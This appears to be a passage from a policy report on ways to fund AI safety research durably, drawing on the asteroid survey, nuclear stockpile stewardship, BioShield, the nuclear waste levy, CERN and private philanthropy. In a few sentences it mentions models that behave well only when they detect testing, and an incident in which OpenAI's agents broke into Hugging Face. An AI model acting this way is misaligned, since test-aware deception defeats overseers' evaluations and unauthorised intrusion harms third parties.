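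Funding for most of the research fell during the 1980s along with the oil price. Oil prices rose again between 2004 and 2008, but research budgets didn't. A shock that people feel through higher prices evidently leads to research funding only while prices stay high, and perhaps only the first time.

The programme did last, however. Outside its six best-funded years, energy research averaged about $2.7 billion a year in 2008 dollars over the other 29 years. A department with permanent staff and several purposes carried on at a lower level long after Apollo had closed. Because AI safety research may be needed into the 2040s, this precedent is less discouraging than its reputation suggests.

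### The asteroid survey

In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit) that are at least a kilometre across. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* notes that NASA accomplished this. NASA used existing ground-based telescopes and spent around $4 million a year.

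The 2005 law set the same percentage for objects of 140 metres or more, with a deadline of 2020. These are far more numerous and much fainter, and finding them in time would have required a new space telescope, which Congress did not fund. Dreier (2019) reports in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that the survey continued for five years on less than $4 million a year, below the travel budget of NASA's headquarters.

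| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | Nothing, four years after the law |
| 2012 | 20.4 | The White House planned to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | 40.5 | NASA proposed to bring a small asteroid near the Moon for astronauts to visit |
| 2017 | 60 | Congress added money for DART, a test of deflecting an asteroid |
| 2019 | 157 | DART became a full project and took $98 million of the total |
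| 2023 | 138 | NASA committed to building the space telescope |

Casey Dreier, who follows space policy for The Planetary Society, argues that the money came when the survey became useful to somebody else. The human spaceflight programme needed a suitable asteroid. The Maryland laboratory that ran DART was running out of planetary missions, and members of Congress began to fund the project before NASA formally asked for it. In February 2013 a meteor injured more than 1,000 people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and SpacePolicyOnline says this galvanised interest. But the meteor can't explain the doubling in 2014, because the White House had already settled that year's request.

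The legal date still had some use, because auditors could measure NASA's progress against it. In 2020 NASA's inspector general found that the agency had consistently underfunded the survey and, without a space telescope, would probably not reach 90% until 2040, as SpaceRef reported. The auditors recommended that NASA ask Congress for the money, and NASA later committed to the telescope, called NEO Surveyor. In 2022 Congress ordered NASA to prioritize the telescope and to report every year until it reaches the goal.

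By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of the objects, half of the 90% the law required by 2020, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The share had been 24% in September 2014, and at that pace the survey would reach 90% in the late 2040s. The NEO Surveyor telescope should speed it up, but a shortage of money has already delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The telescope may need 12 years to finish the survey, which would put completion in 2040, the same year the auditors had earlier estimated for finishing without it.

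Future funding is no more secure. Current projections show a steep drop after fiscal year 2027, once NASA has paid for the telescope. In May 2025 one full-time civil servant was running the office responsible for this work. That spring the White House proposed to cut NASA's science funding by 47%, and Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* connects the proposal to the asteroid work. Congress rejected most of the cut in January 2026.

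A deadline set by law seems to work when an agency can meet it with the tools and money it already has. If the goal requires a billion-dollar instrument, someone still has to secure the funding in the usual way.

### Nuclear weapons without tests

The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, after conducting more than a thousand. As its weapons aged, their plutonium slowly changed and their plastics and explosives decayed, but engineers could no longer set one off to see if it still worked. In 1993 Congress told the Department of Energy to find other ways to check, which led to stockpile stewardship. Each year, technicians take apart a sample of weapons and look for defects. Physicists study how the materials behave in laboratory experiments and combine the results with old test data in very large computer simulations.

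The programme has no end date, because no finding settles the question for good, but the weapons must be assessed every year. President Clinton introduced a yearly certification in 1995, when he committed the country to a treaty banning all tests, and Congress wrote an annual assessment into law in 2002. The heads of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) and the general or admiral in charge of nuclear forces must each report whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs to resume testing to be sure. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass their reports to the President unchanged, and the President forwards them to Congress.

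This helps sustain the budget in a way that a distant target can't. Each director has to sign a judgement within the year and needs fresh evidence for it. When inspectors find a defect, the directors need research to tell whether it matters. If Congress cut that research deeply, a director could write that he or she could no longer vouch for a weapon. Congress would then have to pay, resume test explosions or rely on weapons that nobody would vouch for, and most members would find paying the easiest.

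The Department of Energy's annual spending on weapons work rose from a little over $3 billion in the mid-1990s to about $19 billion in fiscal year 2025, before adjusting for inflation. The assessment explains only part of the increase. Much of the recent growth pays for rebuilt factories and refurbished warheads, while research receives roughly $3 billion a year. The laboratories are also large employers with loyal supporters in Congress. Treaty politics helped too, as President Obama promised $85 billion over ten years for the weapons complex in 2010 while he was seeking Senate votes for an arms treaty with Russia. Both parties also consider the weapons essential, which is not true of AI safety research.

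The asteroid survey shows that an annual duty can fail to protect a budget without those supports. NASA also has to report to Congress every year, but its budget is still due to fall. The report describes progress towards a target, so nobody has to declare that the Earth is safe for another year, and no hard decision follows if the answer is bad.

### A target date for AI safety

Several people have proposed an Apollo programme for AI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, call for an open, civilian programme to develop AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Safety and security research is one of its seven parts, alongside energy supply, data and the spread of AI through the economy.

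The cuts of 1968 suggest that if the declared goal were to build the system first, Congress would protect the money for building it when funds ran short, and would cut safety research as it cut space science. Safety research would do better if the goal couldn't be met without it. Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon and return him safely to the Earth, so the goal couldn't be met if the crew died. NASA also flew 21 robotic missions to the Moon in seven years because the engineers had to know what the surface was like before anybody landed on it.

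A similar promise for AI would need a way to tell that a system was safe, and alignment has no agreed test of completion. A team can show that a model behaves well in every situation it has tried, but the model will face new situations in use, and it may behave well in tests because it can detect that it is being tested. A result for one model may not hold for a more capable successor. Researchers also don't agree on whose intentions a system should follow when its developer, its user and the public want different things. When OpenAI set itself a four-year target for alignment in 2023, its standard of success was to convince other researchers, who could disagree for years about whether the target had been met.

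John Logsdon, a leading historian of the Apollo decision, argues in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the Moon was an unusual target because reaching it took a great deal of money and known engineering, but no major new invention or change in how people behave. Alignment probably needs new science and certainly needs companies to change what they do.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Science of Moonshots* describes two programmes that began without a known method, one that failed and one that succeeded. The Human Brain Project spent ten years and €1 billion on a plan to simulate a whole brain, and ended in 2023 without doing so. Many scientists had said from the start that the technology was nowhere near ready. Critics said much the same of the Human Genome Project in 1990, because the existing way of reading DNA was too slow and expensive. Its leaders made faster sequencing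 their first goal. The equivalent for AI safety would be to fund better measurement first and put off any promise to solve alignment by a given year.

### Measurable milestones

A milestone need not cover the whole problem. For example, a government might ask for independent auditors to succeed nine times out of ten at finding a harmful behaviour deliberately planted in a model. Anyone could check the result, because the people who planted the behaviour know the answer. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, though, and a field paid to pass this test will get good at finding planted flaws in particular.

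A goal set as a percentage of flaws found, like the 90% goal for asteroids, requires an estimate of how many flaws exist. NASA estimates the number of asteroids by counting those in part of the sky. Testers could try to estimate the number of flaws by having two teams work separately on the same model. Suppose the first team finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first team caught 12 of the second team's 30, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of all the flaws, there are about 100, and the two teams together have found 58 of them.

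The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the teams don't search in the same places. Both assumptions fail for the flaws that matter most, such as a behaviour that a model shows only when nobody is testing it. Two teams could agree closely and both miss it. Estimates of completeness have changed a good deal even for asteroids, which behave the same whether or not anyone is observing them. In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General estimated that the asteroid survey was about 10% complete, while its 2025 audit gives 24% for the same month.

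Narrow milestones are still worth having, because a numerical target at least makes it possible to show that a programme is behind. The 2025 audit criticises officials for being unable to say how they would measure progress on half of NASA's eight planetary defence goals. It cites the 90% target as a good example, although NASA had missed it.

### Forecasts used as deadlines

People who expect very capable AI soon sometimes treat their forecast as the deadline. This explains why the money can't wait, and it avoids having to define success, since the work only has to be as far along as possible by then. But nobody can choose a forecast the way Kennedy chose his date, to which Webb added a margin. A government can still pick from forecasts that range from the late 2020s to 2050, and a finance ministry looking for savings will prefer the latest.

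The larger problem comes when an early date passes without the predicted event. A forecaster who gives some system a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 thinks it probably won't, but the public will remember only the date. After a few such dates pass, ministers may stop listening just as the danger is growing.

A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the forecasters with early dates expect the danger within five years, with each year equally likely, and a minister thinks there is an even chance that they are right. If they are wrong, the danger comes after those five years or never. The chance that it arrives in the first year is then 10%. After three quiet years, the chance that the forecasters are right has fallen from 50% to 29%, but the chance that the danger arrives in the fourth year has risen to 14%, because if they are right only two years remain. A minister who cut the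 budget then because the forecasters had lost credibility would be cutting it when the danger was more likely to arrive in the next year than it had been at the start.

The numbers are invented, and after enough quiet years the early forecast is wrong. The example is still a reason not to build a budget on a single date. A missed target does less damage than a missed forecast, because people conclude from a failed forecast that there was less to worry about. When NASA missed its target of finding 90% of the asteroids by 2020, the asteroids were still there, and Congress responded by demanding the telescope.

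Asteroid warnings show that forecasters can publicly revise an alarming estimate without ruining their reputation. NASA must notify the government if an object more than ten metres across has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. Asteroid 2024 YR4 passed that level in January 2025, and by February better observations had lowered the estimate to almost zero. At a congressional hearing that spring, members discussed the scare and worried about cuts to the asteroid search. The astronomers had said beforehand what probability would trigger a warning and how new observations would change the estimate. AI forecasters could do part of this by publishing probabilities for several years ahead and naming the results that would make them revise those probabilities. They can't match the astronomers' accuracy, because AI has no equivalent of orbital mechanics.

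### An annual assessment

A recurring assessment suits AI safety best of the four devices because it needs no date and no agreed definition of a solved problem. Assessors judge whether the evidence is good enough for the systems that exist now, and they repeat this every year as new systems appear.

A law could require named officials to assess the most capable models each year. They would have to state which dangerous capabilities they can reliably detect, whether the developers' controls would hold if a model worked against them, and what research they would need to answer with more confidence. The last requirement would bring in money, because if a minister refused to fund the research, there would be a signed record of which questions the government had chosen to leave unanswered. In Britain, AISI would be the natural choice to write the assessment, since it already examines models before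 release. The evidence could include safety cases, which are companies' structured arguments that their systems are safe.

The nuclear assessors have an easier task because they look after a few designs that hardly change and can compare them with the results of a thousand explosions. An AI assessor would face new models several times a year, built by private companies that may not grant full access, and would often have to answer "we can't tell." That answer could be useful in the first year, but officials might come to accept it by the fifth.

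The assessors would also have an interest in the outcome. A laboratory that depends on research money benefits from finding problems that need research, while an institute that depends on the companies' cooperation has a reason to find few problems. The nuclear law partly addresses this by requiring the laboratories to set up internal teams of experts to challenge the findings. It also allows the military commander, who doesn't receive the research money, to disagree. An AI assessment would need someone who is similarly independent of the money and able to disagree. A national cyber security agency might be suitable, because it would have to deal with the consequences if the assessors were wrong.

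Deciding what should follow a bad assessment is harder. For nuclear weapons, the alternative to good research is a test explosion, which almost nobody in government wants. AI has no such default. If the assessors report that they can't vouch for a model and the company releases it anyway, a finance ministry can ignore the assessment with little consequence, just as it can ignore NASA's annual asteroid report.

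## How a budget can be protected from year to year

A government required to publish its unanswered safety questions every year would still fund the research to answer them from an annual budget. A five-year research project needs funding approved in five budget votes, and it can lose any of them for reasons unrelated to the research.

### How an annual appropriation is won and lost

Congress funds a federal office through two kinds of law. An authorisation establishes the office and specifies a sum that Congress may later give it. An appropriation lets the office spend money, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

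The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the small federal office that tests frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets its money through its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The President starts the process by requesting a budget, which Congress can ignore. For fiscal year 2026, the administration requested $22.7 billion for the science agencies, while the Senate committee's bill contained $33.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Members of Congress also lobby the few colleagues who write the bills. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) is one such appeal to the leaders of the House committee and subcommittee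 that handle NIST.

The wording of an appropriation can matter as much as the total. The Senate Appropriations Committee reports that Congress rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work for 2026 and gave the agency $1.847 billion. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*, lawmakers directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million on CAISI. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million.

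CAISI also received $10 million in each of the two years before that. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that it could use more, and Representative Jay Obernolte said it needed about $100 million a year (FedScoop, *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. He had proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right amount (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million. Even if Congress authorised one of these sums, it would still have to appropriate the money each year.

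Congress often fails to pass its spending bills before the fiscal year starts, and instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate. The stopgap for fiscal year 2027 runs to 11 December 2026 and bars new programmes unless Congress makes an exception (Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026)). By late November the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none (Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026)), and the White House was already preparing for another stopgap, to the end of March (Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026)). An established laboratory can get through such a delay fairly easily, but an office that was due to grow tenfold would spend half the year at its old size.

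An office can also lose money after Congress has approved it. The President may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation, and can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If he asks within the last 45 days of the fiscal year, money available only for that year can expire before Congress acts. The Trump administration used this method, called a pocket rescission, on $4.9 billion of foreign aid in August 2025. The Democrats who expect to lead the appropriations committees from January 2027 want to restrict the practice.

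### How long AISI and CAISI can plan ahead

In early December 2026, CAISI knew its funding rate only for about the next week. NIST's research money normally stays available until the agency spends it, so CAISI doesn't have to use it all by the end of each September. But its managers can't promise a new employee that next year's money will arrive.

The British Parliament also votes on spending every year, but the Treasury sets limits for each department several years ahead. The 2025 spending review fixed day-to-day budgets up to March 2029. When the government created AISI in 2023, it said it would keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI could show it still needed the money. Neither commitment is law, so a minister can move money within the department and a new chancellor can reopen the plan. The government announced £120 million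 for AISI in October 2026 but did not state the period it would cover.

AISI's budget is also much larger. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios may differ because they start from different figures for CAISI, whose operating budget IFP puts at $15 million. Eight times $10 million and almost six times $15 million both put AISI's budget at something like $80–90 million a year.

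Protecting CAISI's budget wouldn't have protected its work in 2026. The White House removed a new director after four days, the centre stopped publishing its model assessments, and in the autumn its officials began reporting informally to the White House, according to the Associated Press and Transformer. Some people hope being closer to the President will bring the centre more money, but it could also make the centre's findings easier to suppress.

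The US government also funds AI safety research through AI Forge, a programme run by the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), with help from CAISI. It covers interpretability, control of AI systems and robustness against attack, and a second round added ways to verify that a system is trustworthy. The launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), justifies the public funding by saying that many of the problems most important to national security lack immediate commercial uses.

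Universities lead the AI Forge projects, and a nonprofit administers the forum where universities work with companies and government. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (Marge, 2026) described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. According to Manifund, the second round offered American universities about $1.5 million over one year, with abstracts due on 6 November. Participants are expected to share the resulting intellectual property, preferably as open source (EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*).

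By August, 129 institutions had joined the forum, but GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed no active projects. Giving each institution one $1.5 million award would cost about $194 million. A professor can use a one-year award to buy computing time or extend a current staff member's contract, but it's a poor basis for taking on a doctoral student, who needs about five years of support. NSF, which funds much of American academic science, may not be able to fill the gap. The President asked to cut its budget by nearly 55% for 2027, and the House bill would cut it by 20%, to $7.0 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

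### Money voted years ahead: Project BioShield

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government wanted vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. It would be almost the only buyer, and companies doubted that Congress would still want the products after years of development. Congress therefore appropriated $5.6 billion in advance for Project BioShield, to cover the ten fiscal years from 2004 to 2013.

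BioShield's money was protected because Congress had to pass a new law to take any of it back, whereas it can end a programme with an annual budget by leaving it out of the next bill. The BioShield law also limited the fund to buying products against officially identified threats.

Congress passed such laws anyway, and between 2009 and 2013 it moved about $2.3 billion, two-fifths of the fund, to other purposes. Most of this paid for the later stages of developing countermeasures, and some went to pandemic flu and basic research. The reserve let the appropriations committees pay for these programmes without finding new money that year.

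The transfers were partly a correction to BioShield's original rules, which let it pay for a product only on delivery. Small companies therefore had to find investors for the long, expensive trials. In 2004, BioShield awarded its first large contract, worth $877.5 million, to a small company called VaxGen for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen ran into technical trouble, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006, having paid very little but lost two years. That year, Congress created an agency to fund the development work that BioShield couldn't, and later gave it much of BioShield's money.

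The remaining $3.3 billion or so bought anthrax vaccine, botulism antitoxin, a smallpox drug and 20 million doses of a newer smallpox vaccine, which also works against mpox, a related disease. But when mpox reached the United States in May 2022, nearly all the doses had expired, and the national stockpile held only about 2,400 usable ones. The protected money had paid for the doses but had not ensured that anyone would replace them.

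When the ten years ended, BioShield went back to annual appropriations. Congress authorised $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018 but appropriated about $2.2 billion, starting with only $255 million in 2014. By the early 2020s, though, the annual budget had passed $750 million, more than the original fund's average of $560 million a year. So a programme can do better in annual budgets once it has suppliers, results and supporters, which the advance money had helped BioShield to gain.

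Money granted in advance is much less safe when one party opposes the programme. In 2022 a Democratic Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, about $80 billion to spend over ten years. Within three years Congress had taken back more than half. Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026) describes a series of cuts that Republicans secured and a temporary protection for the remaining money.

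An equivalent for AI safety could be a $1 billion fund for CAISI and university research, released over ten years at Obernolte's $100 million a year. It would be a far smaller target for cuts than the tax agency's fund, and the House committee's unanimous vote for Obernolte's bill suggests that neither party objects to the centre itself. A draft AI bill would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The BioShield precedent also suggests that the fund's purpose should be broad enough to cover salaries and computing as well as finished products, or Congress may have to divert the money to make it useful.

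### A levy paid into a fund: nuclear waste

A levy appears to avoid the appropriations contest, because an industry pays the money for a stated purpose. The United States tried this with nuclear waste. A 1982 law required companies that produced nuclear electricity to pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund, a cost they passed on to their customers. In return, the Department of Energy promised to start taking their used fuel by 31 January 1998.

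The charge brought in about $750 million a year through several changes of government. The law and the department's contracts with the power companies protected this income. But the department still needed an annual appropriation to spend it, and that spending had to fit under the same budget limits as other energy programmes. The receipts reduced the federal deficit whether or not the department spent them, so members of Congress had a reason to leave the money unspent.

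The site caused even more trouble. In 1987 Congress ordered the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and most of the state's politicians opposed the project from then on. The department spent around $15 billion on the repository programme, including money for military waste, without storing any fuel there. President Obama's administration abandoned the site in 2010 but kept collecting the charge. A federal court objected in 2013 that the department had no plan to justify the payments, and the charge fell to zero in May 2014.

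By then the fund held more than $30 billion, and it has kept growing through interest. The power companies have sued over the broken promise and won more than $10 billion in damages and settlements, which taxpayers have paid separately from the fund. The levy raised money reliably, but it didn't get the waste buried.

Finland's nuclear companies pay into a state fund outside the national budget, and they remain responsible for building the nuclear waste repository, which they have dug at Onkalo on the west coast. Finland also had a willing host town, so the form of the fund isn't the only reason the project advanced. Still, a levy for AI safety research should go to a body that can spend it without another vote.

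Britain already has a compulsory levy that pays for research into an industry's harms. Since April 2025, gambling companies have paid up to 1.1% of what they win from customers. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, with a fifth for research and the rest for prevention and treatment. The levy replaced a voluntary system that made researchers depend on the industry's goodwill.

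Legislators can also respond to a levy by cutting the ordinary budget for the same work, so that the researchers gain nothing. American drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their products since 1992, and the law lets the regulator collect these fees only while Congress keeps the regulator's other funding above a set level. An AI levy could include the same condition.

### What a charge on AI spending would raise

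Proposed charges differ mainly in what they would tax. Jones ends his paper on existential risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of their revenue from models, though he intended this to help displaced workers rather than fund research. A government could also tax companies' capital spending, which they already report to investors.

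Suppose the rate is 0.5% of annual capital spending above $10 billion. The table applies this rate to the four largest spenders' guidance for 2026, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

| Company | Capital spending, 2026 | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Google | $200 billion | $0.95 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $0.80 billion |
| Meta | $140 billion | $0.65 billion |
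| **Total** | **$730 billion** | **$3.45 billion** |

This is nearly twice the outside funding expected for AI safety worldwide in 2026. It amounts to about $9.5 million a day, which is close to CAISI's annual budget.

Researchers couldn't use $3.45 billion well in the first year, and the receipts would fall sharply if the companies stopped building. A fund could deal with both problems by paying out a fifth of its balance each year. Ignoring interest, if capital spending stayed level, the fund would pay $690 million in the first year and $2.3 billion in the fifth. If capital spending then halved, receipts would fall by 53%, to $1.6 billion, but payments by only 6%, to $2.2 billion. The fund would by then hold about $9 billion, so it would need better protection from appropriators than BioShield's fund had.

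The companies would pass some of the cost on to customers. If buildings and chips account for half the price of renting compute, a 0.5% levy on them would raise that price by at most 0.25%, which most customers wouldn't notice. It's reasonable for people who use AI to pay towards making it safe, just as users of nuclear electricity paid towards disposing of its waste.

Companies might build their data centres abroad to avoid a levy. A levy of 0.5% is small compared with differences in electricity prices and planning delays, so it would probably move few projects, but a levy of 10% could move more. Companies could also lease data centres, so the law would have to count long leases as capital spending. A charge on advanced chips is harder to avoid, because few companies design them and the seller could pay the tax wherever the buyer installs them. American chip designers would object that foreign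 rivals didn't pay it.

A capital levy would also be imperfectly targeted. Amazon's spending includes warehouses, for instance, while Anthropic would pay only indirectly because it rents much of its compute. A charge on frontier AI companies would fall more directly on the source of the risk, but there are fewer of them and their finances are less stable. A capital levy would also give its fund a financial interest in the industry's growth, since more data centres would bring in more money for safety research.

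### A required share for safety

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers asked companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A law could make this compulsory for frontier companies. Their safety funding would then grow with their research budgets, and appropriators couldn't take it because it would never pass through a legislature.

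Giving safety a third of all research compute would be a large change. Gan's model starts with 50% of compute going to capability research and 5% to safety, so a third of research compute would be just over 18% of all compute, more than three and a half times safety's starting share.

The law would have to specify what the share is measured against. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment over four years. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of its starting compute is only 1.25% of what it has four years later. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work less than a year after making the pledge.

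Companies required to devote a set share of their spending to safety research could comply by relabelling work they already do. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, is part of alignment but also improves the product, so managers could choose which budget to put it in. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a set percentage of their sales. Zhao Chen and colleagues, writing in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending that companies reported. Relabelling may be easier with AI safety research, because experts still argue over what counts as safety research, whereas the Chinese companies had an established accounting category.

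Auditors could check part of this. As Gan notes, compute can be measured, and cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Auditors would find it much harder to tell whether a training run served safety or capability, and one run can serve both.

Brazil leaves less room for relabelling by requiring companies to spend some of the money elsewhere. Since the late 1990s it has required oil companies to spend 1% of the gross revenue from their most productive fields on research, and many of the contracts reserve about half of that for outside universities and institutes. An AI law could let a company count its own audited safety work towards part of its required share and require it to pay the rest to independent researchers. A required share of one third would still be very hard to police at the start. A smaller share with a narrow list of qualifying work, such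 as testing by outsiders and published interpretability research, would lose less to relabelling.

### Treaty contributions: CERN and the Super Collider

National governments can also commit to one another to fund a project. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has been funded this way since 1954. Its member states pay in proportion to their national income, so they don't have to negotiate each country's share from scratch every year. Its budget is around 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth.

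The United States funded its rival machine, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, mostly with annual appropriations. When President Reagan approved it in 1987, the estimate was $4.4 billion. By 1993 the estimate had passed $10 billion, and the large foreign contributions the government had counted on, mainly from Japan, hadn't come. That June the House voted 280 to 150 to stop the project, and Congress cancelled it in October. By then the project had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of a planned 54-mile tunnel.

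CERN approved its own new machine, the Large Hadron Collider, fourteen months later. Germany pressed for savings in 1996, and CERN's members cut their planned contributions by somewhere between 7% and 10%. In 2001 managers found that the project would cost about a fifth more than expected. CERN cut other research, borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank and started the machine several years late, in 2008. Its physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

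A single parliament couldn't cancel CERN's collider. A council of member countries sets the budget by majority vote, and a country that wants to stop paying has to leave the treaty, losing its influence and much of its scientists' access. In May 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave, because CERN took up most of his budget for international research bodies. Scientists protested, and the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

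The Super Collider had other weaknesses, including rising costs and benefits concentrated in one state, so its cancellation doesn't isolate the effect of the treaty. CERN also saved a great deal of money by reusing a tunnel it already had. But the planned space station survived a House vote to cancel it by a single vote in the same week of June 1993. It had formal agreements with Europe, Japan and Canada and was about to bring in Russia. Its contractors were spread across many states, which surely helped too.

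### A laboratory for AI safety on the same terms

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested a CERN for AI in 2017. In 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth, who soon became the first chair of what is now AISI, proposed a secure, government-run facility that would be the only place allowed to build the most powerful systems. A laboratory that did only safety research would be cheaper and require less of AI companies, but it would need access to their models.

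CERN's formula, under which members pay in proportion to national income, would make such a laboratory heavily dependent on the United States. If the members were the United States, the European Union countries, Britain, Japan and Canada, the American share would be about half. The United States has left international bodies before, and when it stopped paying UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, in 2011, the agency lost 22% of its budget. A cap on the largest share would limit the damage from a withdrawal, but the other members would have to pay more from the start.

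Steady contributions also suit a collider better than an AI laboratory. The tunnel at CERN has housed two generations of machines since the 1980s, while AI chips become outdated within a few years. A laboratory with a flat budget could soon lack the compute to study the newest models unless companies lent it some. The treaty would be most useful for paying permanent staff, whose salaries are easier to predict.

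### Money tied to outdated aims

The protections that keep money from being diverted also make the money harder to redirect when the aims turn out to be wrong. The Nuclear Waste Fund was tied to Yucca Mountain long after the politics there had failed. BioShield began with anthrax and smallpox because of the fears of 2001, and Congress had to change the law before it could use the reserve for flu. A ten-year fund for AI safety designed in 2016 would have predated the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A detailed list of research topics from that year would have missed most of the present field.

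A legislature can fix the amount of research funding for a long period and let another body revise the topics often. DARPA plans to update AI Forge's list of research challenges every six months (DARPA, 2026). The second list already includes keeping control of AI systems that carry out research on their own, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*. Such frequent revisions would be disruptive if current projects had to follow them, since even a one-year project would span two new lists. It would work better to apply each new list only to new awards and let researchers finish existing projects with money that Congress had already set aside.

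## Money from philanthropists and AI companies

Rich donors can fund AI safety research without a legislature's consent, which levies, advance appropriations and treaties all require. A few donors funded this research for years before any government did.

### Why donors can pay before a crisis

Donors don't face elections, and those who pay for prevention spend only their own money. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical case but wouldn't win a majority vote and have no obvious market.

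Donors also have few people to persuade, and they can accept a high risk of failure. A donor who funds ten projects can be satisfied if only one succeeds. Berger says Coefficient took up AI safety about ten years ago, when most people found the subject strange, because it saw a small chance of a very large outcome.

Coefficient helped Redwood Research get started and still funds it, and Berger says Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of the two main outside groups that OpenAI asked to analyse the incident. If donors had waited for such an incident before funding safety research, OpenAI would have had fewer independent experts to ask.

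Donors are also free to stop at any time. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to one researcher in October 2026, three days after announcing it, because the fund objected to his public statements. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived.

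### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety have risen about sixfold in two years. In its September 2026 account, it explains that it now spends less time investigating proposals. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

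Grants have become larger too. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for global catastrophic risks came in 2026. The $160 million for Resolution is its largest grant for AI safety. A new programme, Project Tailwind, offers founders of new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient still expects to reject many good proposals, and says staff time is the main limit on its work.

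Some of this money moves people between organisations in the field. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist of AISI in July 2025. Berger says government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Well-funded private organisations are presumably part of the reason. Irving may achieve more at Resolution than he could have at AISI, but the government lost a senior scientist.

Coefficient funds this work mainly because it believes very capable AI may be close. Private funding therefore still depends on a sense of crisis, although only a few people have to share it. Coefficient works on about a dozen causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, so its donors could easily move money elsewhere if very capable AI seemed much further away in 2030, even if the work still seemed worth doing.

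Coefficient's other reason is that it expects many new donors. It wants organisations to grow now so that they can use the new money well, but it admits that nobody knows how much will come or when. If the donors don't come, Coefficient alone will have to keep paying the people those organisations hired.

### The collapse of FTX

Researchers had relied on a new fortune once before. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on long-term risks, including AI. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It let outside experts approve grants, which made decisions faster. By September it had committed about $160 million.

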